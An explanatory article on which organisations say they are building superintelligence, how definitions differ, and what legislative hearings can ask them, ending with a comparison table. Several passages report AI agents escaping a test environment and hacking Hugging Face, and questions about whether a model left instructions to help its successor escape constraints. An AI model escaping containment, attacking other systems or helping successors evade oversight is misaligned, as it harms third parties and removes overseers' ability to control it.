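# Who is trying to build superintelligence, and what legislatures learn by calling them to testify

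## Superintelligence and legislative hearings: the background

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers do not agree on whether any system has reached it or ever could. A few companies say they are trying to build it. At a legislative hearing, committee members question witnesses; the UK Parliament calls this an oral evidence session. Since May 2023, committees have called the heads of those companies, their former employees, and scientists whose research made the technology possible, and asked them what they are building and whether anyone can control it.

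### What counts as superintelligence

Most definitions of superintelligence descend from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he used the word for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that is merely as good as a capable person does not qualify. Chess programs don't qualify either, because although they have beaten the best human players for decades, they can do nothing else. Bostrom's definition does not include a test. No exam can settle whether a model greatly exceeds people at diplomacy, for example, so two honest experts can look at the same system and disagree about how close it is to superintelligence.

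Legislators use looser definitions of superintelligence. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for British MPs, describes artificial superintelligence as a hypothetical AI with "a greater intellectual capacity than humans". It notes that people still debate whether such an AI is possible and whether anyone could control it.

A bill that would ban superintelligence needs a firmer definition of it. The American lawmakers Sanders and Casar unveiled such a bill in September 2026, and their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offers two alternative tests. A system counts if it has, or someone could easily modify it to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other capabilities. The wording that Common Dreams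 quoted in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* makes the first test stricter, requiring the AI to exceed human performance and to do so "across most domains".

Those versions differ widely. "Match" includes a system that only equals people, which Bostrom would exclude, and "a broad range of tasks" is vague enough that a prosecutor might argue it covers models already on sale. A chief executive who tells a committee "we have not built superintelligence" could therefore be right under only one of the wordings.

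In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman look ahead to superintelligence and argue for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. On that view some superintelligence is acceptable, whereas Sanders and Casar would allow none. Since both sides could say they favour limits on superintelligence, a committee has good reason to settle the definition before it asks anything else.

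People most often confuse superintelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* defines AGI in the usual way, as human-equivalent AI, and places it between single-task systems and superintelligence. In this usage, the benchmark for AGI is a competent person, while the benchmark for superintelligence is the best people in every field. Companies do not always keep the two terms distinct. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is already more than human equivalence. But that definition considers only paid work, and a system could outperform most employees at most jobs without coming near Bostrom's standard for superintelligence.

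### Frontier models and automated AI research

Superintelligence does not exist, so committees mostly ask about things that already exist. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Organisations that train such models themselves are called frontier developers, a term that excludes, for example, a bank that rents one to answer customers. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, so a law that regulates "frontier models" has to set a threshold. California's frontier AI law of 2025 set it at more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations used in training. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it does not adjust as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

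Automated AI research means using AI systems to design and train their successors. The work includes thinking of a change to the model or its training data, writing the code, running the experiment on expensive computers and judging whether the result is an improvement. A company can automate one of these steps and leave the others to people. This is called recursive self-improvement when the gains compound, with each model helping to make the next one stronger or quicker to develop. Many of those who expect superintelligence expect it to come this way, since progress would no longer depend on how many good researchers a company can hire. Sceptics reply that the supply of computing power and the time experiments take would still limit the pace.

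Definitions of recursive self-improvement also differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI systems helping to build new models "with little human involvement", and reports that the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, was adding disclosure and audit duties for it. According to Common Dreams, Casar's target is AI that builds better versions of itself with no human input. A developer whose engineers approve every training run can tell a questioner that it doesn't meet the second definition, even if it does much of what the first describes.

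Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has proposed a rule that avoids the dispute. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he asked Congress in November 2026 to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train future ones. This waiting period depends on a date rather than on a judgement about how much the humans contributed, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as using a model to train another.

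### "Super Intelligence" in American official usage

Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, rather than superintelligence. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the country would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He signed an executive order to that effect a week later. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing technical term.

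The order binds federal agencies in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Its definition clause, as printed in Business Today, gives "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, which plausibly includes a spam filter.

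According to *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress can adopt. Trump went further in late November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, when he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory.

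Writers usually spell the hypothetical system as one word, "superintelligence", and the official label as two capitalised words, "Super Intelligence". People at a hearing can't hear the difference. The distinction can also be lost in print, as when Common Dreams rendered Trump's line at the UN as "We will only encourage superintelligence". If an agency official testifies that her department "uses Super Intelligence in forty programmes", she may mean forty pieces of ordinary software. The member questioning her should get her to clarify this during the hearing, so that it is in the transcript.

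### What a hearing is, and what it is for

In the US Congress, a committee's chair chooses the subject of a hearing and invites the witnesses, who send in written statements and then speak for about five minutes each. Members question them in turn, usually for five minutes at a time, and may send further questions in writing. The committee then publishes a transcript. A select committee in the UK Parliament normally holds several such sessions within one inquiry, collects written evidence and publishes a report, to which the government replies.

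A private briefing leaves no public transcript, and companies often prefer it. An engineer can discuss a security flaw that nobody should describe in public, and members can admit what they do not understand. But members cannot easily quote what they heard, and nobody outside the room can compare it with what the company told someone else. Committees can also hold a formal hearing behind closed doors. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, faced a private hearing and a public one in the same week of December 2026.

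A court decides a dispute between particular parties under rules of evidence, and its judgment binds them. A legislative committee cannot convict anyone or award damages, but its members may ask questions that a judge would not allow. They may seek opinions, forecasts and second-hand accounts, and ask about a machine that does not exist yet. They can also ask whether existing law is any good. A regulator investigates whether a firm has broken existing law, does much of that work in confidence, and may impose a penalty or reach a settlement.

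Committees hold hearings for three purposes, and a single session often serves more than one. The most familiar purpose is to inform legislation. For example, before setting Amodei's waiting period at 60 or 90 days in statute, legislators would want to ask people who train models whether either length would slow anything down, and ask a rival of Anthropic's what it would cost.

Hearings also let legislators oversee the government, which in AI means asking what ministries and agencies knew, permitted or bought. Chip exports are a current example. In November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records. According to Lau and colleagues, they showed that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by May. A committee can ask Huang what Nvidia requested, but it also needs to call officials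 to learn why they agreed.

The remaining purpose is to put statements on the public record. Executives already say a great deal in essays and interviews, but there they choose the timing and the words. At a hearing, they have to answer other people's questions, and those people can ask again. Legislators neglect this purpose most often because its value may only appear years later, when somebody compares the transcript with what the company did.

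### From May 2023 to December 2026

- 16 May 2023: Altman testifies to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee, the first Senate hearing with the chief executive of a frontier developer.
- 25 July 2023: Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell appear before the same subcommittee.
- 13 September 2023: Senators meet Altman, Elon Musk and other executives at a forum closed to the public.
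- 17 September 2024: The subcommittee hears insiders, among them a former OpenAI researcher and a former member of its board.
- 8 May 2025: Altman returns to the Senate, this time before the Commerce Committee.
- July 2026: OpenAI's AI agents escape a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face.
- August 2026: House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic and call for hearings.
- September 2026: The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a dedicated AI law.
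- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil their bill.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the "Super Intelligence" order, and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on safety.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei and Altman, hours apart, call for limits on advanced AI.
- 3 December 2026: Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee.

Before July 2026, legislators who questioned AI executives about loss of control were asking for predictions. The break-in at Hugging Face gave committees a specific event to ask about, with logs and named staff. In the August letters, OpenAI received 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, highlights the question of whether a model left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints, which a company can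 answer from its records.

The developers added to the pressure. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call to slow the pace of frontier development. Their support made it hard for legislators to dismiss the concern as outsiders' alarm. The same month, Anthropic chose not to submit a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing before release. AISI is a government body that tests frontier models with the developers' consent, so a refusal closes off one of governments' few independent sources of information. That makes questioning the company in public more attractive, since legislators would otherwise have to wait for whatever it decides to publish.

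None of this gave the critics the power to compel anyone. The majority party runs US House committees, and the 51 Democrats whose letters Stanciuc (2026) described in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* were in the minority, so they could only ask. The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. On election night Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need to "plant new forests" for the subpoenas, which legally require witnesses to appear or hand over documents. By early December the party had not settled whether a special AI panel or the existing committees would issue them.

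A committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence will have to work out who is trying to build it, and what it can learn by questioning them that it could not learn from their essays, their published test results or their former employees. The accord of 29 September is a poor guide to who is building it, since one of its signatories is Nvidia, whose main business is selling the chips developers use.

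## Identifying the organisations that are trying to build superintelligence

Using the September accord as a witness list has problems beyond Nvidia's presence. Microsoft, which has a team named after superintelligence, did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese developer or any of the small companies that exist only to build superintelligence and have sold nothing yet. A committee can draw up a better list by finding out what each organisation says it is trying to build, how capable its models are, whether it can pay for the next ones, and whether it is trying to get AI to do AI research.

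### The four tests

An organisation passes the aim test if it has said, through its leaders or in official documents, that it is trying to build superintelligence, under that name or another. This evidence is easy to collect, and a witness can hardly dispute their own published words. But companies use different terms for their goals. Google talks about AGI and Anthropic about "powerful AI", and either may mean something at least as capable as what Meta calls superintelligence. So a committee should record how each company defines its goal as well as the name it uses.

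To pass the frontier test, an organisation must have trained a frontier model itself. Public benchmark tables usually show whether a released model qualifies, but they don't cover unreleased ones. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased versions of its Claude model had helped to develop an algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underpins two major security standards. Only the company can tell a committee how far its best internal model is ahead of the one it sells.

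An organisation passes the resources test if it has the compute and money to train several more generations of models. It does not have to own the machines. Anthropic, for example, rents computing on an enormous scale. This test removes gifted start-ups from the list and adds cloud companies that may not want to build superintelligence.

An organisation meets the automation test if it runs a programme to have AI do AI research. Using AI to write code isn't enough, because ordinary software firms do that too. Better evidence would be a target date for automating research, a team assigned to it, or a share of the compute budget set aside for it.

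The list depends heavily on the test. A committee that used only the aim test, and insisted on the word "superintelligence", would call OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and a start-up with no product, but not Google. The frontier test would add Google and drop the start-up. The resources test would bring in Amazon and Nvidia. The automation test gives the shortest list, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top. A committee with time for only three companies should use the automation test, because many expect automated research to be the route to superintelligence, and outsiders know very little about how far it has progressed.

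### OpenAI

OpenAI has named superintelligence as a goal more plainly than most, though its wording shifts. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives the company's mission as ensuring "that AGI benefits all of humanity", but its leaders have gone further. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, argued for developing superintelligence despite the risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, and in June of that year that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* found the language of a later company document much softer than the June line. Altman may have become less confident or only more careful, and a committee can ask him which.

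In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Neither document commits OpenAI to stopping at a particular point.

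OpenAI's stated route to superintelligence is to automate AI research, and it has set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing each other to superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research and development. He put the chance of success at about 50% by the end of 2028. His forecast is that of a well-informed critic, since he resigned because he had lost confidence in the company and no longer sees its internal plans, but he and OpenAI agree on the route. He also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written of his own work, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." If that is typical, people at OpenAI already depend on AI to learn what their AI is doing.

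In the November essay, Altman and Brockman also describe how OpenAI would slow itself down. They want developers to agree on shared limits to superintelligence, and to show that they have enough safeguards in place before they pass each threshold. They favour perplexity as a measure of progress, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

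Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To get the score, take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each word that did come next, average these over the passage, and raise *e* to the power of the result:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i. If the model gave each correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A lower score is better. Two companies can compare scores only if they use the same text and allow for differences in how their models split it into pieces. The score is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people, because language models became better than people at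 predicting the next word years ago. A limit defined relative to human ability would therefore need a second measure.

OpenAI suggests one, in which the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin points out, the essay does not say where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Its most concrete statement is that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. A committee could ask for the dates on which training and testing each stopped and restarted, and for an estimate of that cost.

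OpenAI passes the other two tests easily. It began to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March, and it hasn't yet listed its shares. The business is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its board. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

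### Anthropic

Anthropic is harder to place on the aim test because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, usually avoids the word "superintelligence". He writes instead about "powerful AI", which he defined in 2024 as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. By any ordinary reading, that is superintelligence or very close to it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei admits to racing towards superintelligence. Amodei doesn't quite admit that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz's description fits what the company does better than what Amodei wrote.

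Anthropic justifies building something it considers dangerous by arguing that others will build it anyway. In a passage reproduced by Lawfare, it has called this a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that not building it would deprive people of cures and growth, or leave AI in the hands of authoritarian states. The argument depends on Anthropic behaving differently from its rivals even when that requires sacrifices, which a committee can test by asking for examples and what the company gave up in each case.

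Anthropic's share prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, is the best available evidence of how it plans to reach superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warned that its models could pass their flaws on to later models in ways "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly.

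Five weeks later Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions can just about be reconciled. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that he accepts AI that helps people to develop models, and only wants to prevent AI from building its successor with no human involvement. But much automation falls between the two, and the prospectus gives Anthropic a strong commercial reason to go as far as it can. Legislators could usefully ask Amodei which decisions in developing a model a person must still make, and whether there are fewer of them than a year ago.

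In the essay of 30 November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage, in which a model learns its basic capabilities from a large body of data. Some reports wrongly said that Anthropic had delayed a release, which would have left it with a finished model to use internally. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

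UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are to follow. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of machines to make the models harder to steal. Smaller research runs continue, which Amodei admits will win back some of the lost time. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

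Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's period is less than a quarter of the shortest he recommends. He would answer that a company that waited three months alone would fall behind. If so, legislators can learn little from the voluntary period about how burdensome a compulsory one would be. Diario TI notes that he presents all these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop any of them without breaking a promise.

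Anthropic is widely regarded as being at the frontier. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) dates its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to November 2026. The company is also well funded. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November in the largest share sale in history, which raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that private share sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took the total above $107 billion.

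Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, because the shares had become more valuable, and that the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. A legislator questioning Amodei would therefore do better to ask about compute than about the loss. Before the listing, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Even with the proceeds of the share sale, it has less than a third of that sum. The rest has to come from revenue or new investors, and both depend on the models continuing to improve, which makes it harder for the company to slow down for long.

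Seven founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, control Anthropic through a special class of stock that gives them 50.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect or remove a majority of the board. On Mowshowitz's reading, however, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would run the company only once enough founders had left. A committee that wants to question the people who could order Anthropic to stop should therefore call the founders rather than the trustees.

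### Google DeepMind

Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as head of Google's AI laboratory in August 2026, in a restructuring that followed delays to its models and a series of senior departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). In November he told the Financial Times that AGI remained the laboratory's guiding ambition, though Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that AGI has no agreed definition. Google therefore passes the aim test only if a committee treats AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Kavukcuoglu has talked about the risk of losing control of more capable systems, so he evidently doesn't expect progress to stop at the human level.

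In the same interview he attributed Google's faster progress partly to recursive self-improvement, and promised to keep human oversight of the process. According to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), he did not disclose how large the improvement was or how the training worked, and nothing he said implies that Gemini, Google's family of models, can develop its own successor. His remark puts Google on the list for the automation test, but it could describe anything from a better coding assistant to AI that designs most of the experiments. A committee needs to find out where Google sits in that range, and could ask what proportion of the experiments in the latest training effort were proposed by people.

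Google clearly has the models and the money. It released four versions of Gemini 4 in the autumn, most recently Neon on 18 November. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* puts parent company Alphabet's expected 2026 spending on AI infrastructure and related projects at about $205 billion. Alphabet pays for much of this from its advertising profits and designs its own AI chips, so Google depends less on outside investors than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, and Brin now works with the AI researchers. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran Google DeepMind until August, is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu has to answer for the laboratory's current plans, though a committee that wants its history should still call Hassabis.

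### Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft

Meta's own statements show that it passes the aim test. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the company's votes, wrote in a July 2025 letter that developing superintelligence was "now in sight", and he put Meta's AI work under a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He promises "personal superintelligence", an assistant that knows its users well and helps them pursue their own goals. He also wrote in the letter that Meta had begun to see its AI systems slowly improve themselves. Though "personal superintelligence" could be a product slogan, self-improvement is a research claim, and Meta ought to have the experiments to support it. The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta funds the work from advertising, so it can continue for years without persuading new investors.

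Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build an AGI that would help to understand the universe, and has often predicted that AI will soon be more intelligent than all of humanity. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI. Musk controls the combined company, which raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June. In August, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6, which it presents as a rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

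SpaceXAI also sells computing to a competitor, Anthropic. Hindustan Times quotes their agreement, under which Anthropic will pay up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, with terms that run into 2029. A company sure it could reach superintelligence first might keep that capacity for itself, but Musk may simply have more than his researchers can use, or the rent may fund Grok. The contract gives a committee reason to ask how much computing SpaceXAI has kept for training. The answer would also help with the automation test, where Musk's public predictions are not much of a guide.

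Microsoft aims to build superintelligence, but its models may not be at the frontier. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing AGI on its own. Within weeks of a new agreement, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Microsoft's consumer AI work, announced a superintelligence team. Since March 2026 he has concentrated on superintelligence and on Microsoft's own models. He calls the goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced systems that work within limits on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and don't have unlimited autonomy. A system that was superhuman only at medicine wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition, so Microsoft may be using the word for something considerably less than superintelligence.

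Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, its first large text model trained entirely in-house, in August 2025. The model didn't match the leading ones, and Microsoft still relies heavily on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for its own products. Microsoft has the data centres and profits to catch up, and no single shareholder controls it. It also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so its witness should declare those interests before giving an opinion on how fast the industry should move.

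### Companies founded to build superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company would have "one goal and one product", safe superintelligence, and would release nothing else first, so that commercial pressure could not distract them. Investors had put in about $3 billion by April 2025, when they valued the company at $32 billion. Gross then left for Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive.

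Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, states the aim as clearly as any company, but it fails the frontier test because it has released no model for anyone to assess. Its $3 billion is a lot for a small research group, but equals only about one month of what Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI. Sutskever argues that the field needs new ideas more than larger training runs. If he is right, judging his company by its resources will underrate it. He has also said that he now sees more value in releasing AI gradually, which weakens the original plan to go straight to superintelligence. A committee should ask him what evidence of safety he would want before releasing anything, since outsiders have no product to study.

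David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, has since set up Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue superintelligence through AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human text. Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders include the researcher Richard Socher, is named for its goal and its method, which is to build AI that recursively improves itself. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, but she describes its goal as AI that people can adapt and work with, so by its own account it doesn't belong on this list.

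In August 2026 four of Google's best-known engineers, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, left to found Discovery Loop. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both co-leads of Gemini resigned on the day Google named its new AI chief. People who have built a frontier model once can probably do it again if somebody gives them the computing power. A committee that waits until such a company has a product will miss the period when the founders decide what the company is for and who controls it.

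### Chinese developers

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, is the clearest Chinese case. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. He described three stages: AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Alibaba passes the aim test outright. It has also declared self-improvement as a route, but that isn't evidence of a working programme. It trains the Qwen models and has promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

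Three other companies say they are building AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and funded it with his hedge fund's profits, has said its goal is AGI, and at first he showed little interest in selling products. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, state the same aim. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a research group called Seed that works on long-term questions about general intelligence, but the public mostly sees its AI in consumer products such as the Doubao chatbot. ByteDance builds strong models but, on present evidence, has not declared superintelligence as its aim.

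All five train capable general-purpose models, and several publish the weights. They have less access to the best chips than the American companies do because of export controls. The automation test is very hard to apply to them from abroad, because few of their leaders give interviews on the subject and Western legislatures can't realistically make them testify. A committee can commission translations of their papers, speeches and stock exchange filings. It should be suspicious of an American executive who tells it what Chinese developers intend without citing any of these.

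### Mistral, Amazon, Nvidia and LawZero

Mistral, the leading developer in France, fails the aim test because it has chosen not to pursue superintelligence. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed talk of AGI as quasi-religious, and the company concentrates on models that businesses and governments can run and control themselves. Including it would please European members who want a local witness, and it is still worth calling as a competitor that would have to comply with any new law.

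Amazon has used the name AGI for the organisation that builds its Nova models, by which it has mostly meant AI that can carry out practical tasks on a computer. It has not made superintelligence a stated goal, but it supplies those who might build it. It has invested in Anthropic, which Hindustan Times reports will spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies on the list, invests in some of them and publishes models of its own. Either company could tell a committee a great deal about who is buying computing power and how much, but neither should take a seat that would otherwise go to someone who decides what to train.

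Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in 2025 with about $30 million from donors to develop what he calls Scientist AI. The companies above mostly want agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio wants a system that explains and predicts without having goals of its own, and that could estimate whether an action proposed by someone else's agent would cause harm. A very good Scientist AI might still answer questions better than any human expert. It could therefore be illegal under the first definition in the Sanders and Casar bill, which a system can meet by merely matching people. A committee drafting a ban should ask Bengio whether the wording would cover his own project.

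### Whether the stated aim is marketing

Many people think companies talk about superintelligence to attract investors and recruits, and to make an ordinary software business sound historic. In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Michael Hiltzik counted 42 uses of the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus and noted that the company does not promise to achieve it. Even warnings can help sales, because saying that a product might endanger humanity implies that it is very powerful. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei published his November essay, eleven days after the listing, though investors were also expecting an announcement about encryption.

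Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence against the theory that superintelligence is mainly a sales pitch. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate in interviews, but securities law punishes them for misleading investors in a prospectus, so a careful version of the pitch would be expected there. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic did claim a grand mission and kept self-improvement at the centre of its plan. But he also found that it tried to sound like a normal company and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which is odd if warnings help sales. The long list of risks proves less, since companies routinely disclose a great many, as a specialist in share offerings told CBS News. The computing contracts show that the founders believe in AI as a business, but someone can believe that without believing in superintelligence. How the company divides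 its own staff and computing between products and automated research would distinguish the two beliefs. Kokotajlo told senators that, on recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their compute on research and development, a figure the companies could easily confirm or correct.

A separate objection is that the companies are sincere but mistaken. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, left Meta to work on a different design because he thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence. He argues that predicting text doesn't give a system a reliable model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it, and that more data and computing power won't provide either.

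Recent results are some evidence against this view, but they don't refute it. Business Standard describes work from October in which Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits for eight kinds of problem. It proposed a design, received a score from an automatic evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some designs improved on published ones by a factor of ten or more. This is original technical work, but each attempt could be scored quickly and objectively, which isn't possible for a task like negotiating peace. AI research falls somewhere between the two. A developer can measure whether a change improves a model, but the test takes a lot of computing, and someone still has to judge which changes are worth trying. So it is reasonable to believe that companies will automate much of AI research and still doubt that this will lead to superintelligence.

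A committee can choose its witnesses without deciding who is right. Even if LeCun is correct, companies that are automating their research are reducing people's role in checking it, and legislators can ask about that now.

### The organisations against the four tests

The table is current as of early December 2026. "AGI" in the second column means that the organisation states AGI, but not superintelligence, as its aim, and "unclear" means that the public evidence is inconclusive.

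| Organisation | Stated aim | Model at or near the frontier | Compute and money to continue | Programme to automate AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superintelligence, within limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a target of March 2028 |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", which amounts to much the same | Yes | Yes, if revenue keeps growing | Yes, central to its plan on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes, extent undisclosed |
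| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" | Near | Yes | Claims early signs of self-improvement |
| SpaceXAI | AGI, to understand the universe | Near | Yes, though it rents capacity to Anthropic | Unclear |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |
| Safe Superintelligence | Superintelligence | No released model | Limited | Unclear |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Superintelligence | No released model | Limited | Unclear |
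| Recursive Superintelligence | Superintelligence | No released model | Limited | Yes, by its own description |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence | Near | Yes, with limited access to the best chips | Declared as a later stage |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | AGI | Near | Limited by money and chips | Unclear |
| ByteDance | None declared | Near | Yes, with limited access to the best chips | Unclear |
| Mistral | None; rejects the idea of AGI | No | Limited | Unclear |
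| Amazon | AGI, in a practical sense | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |
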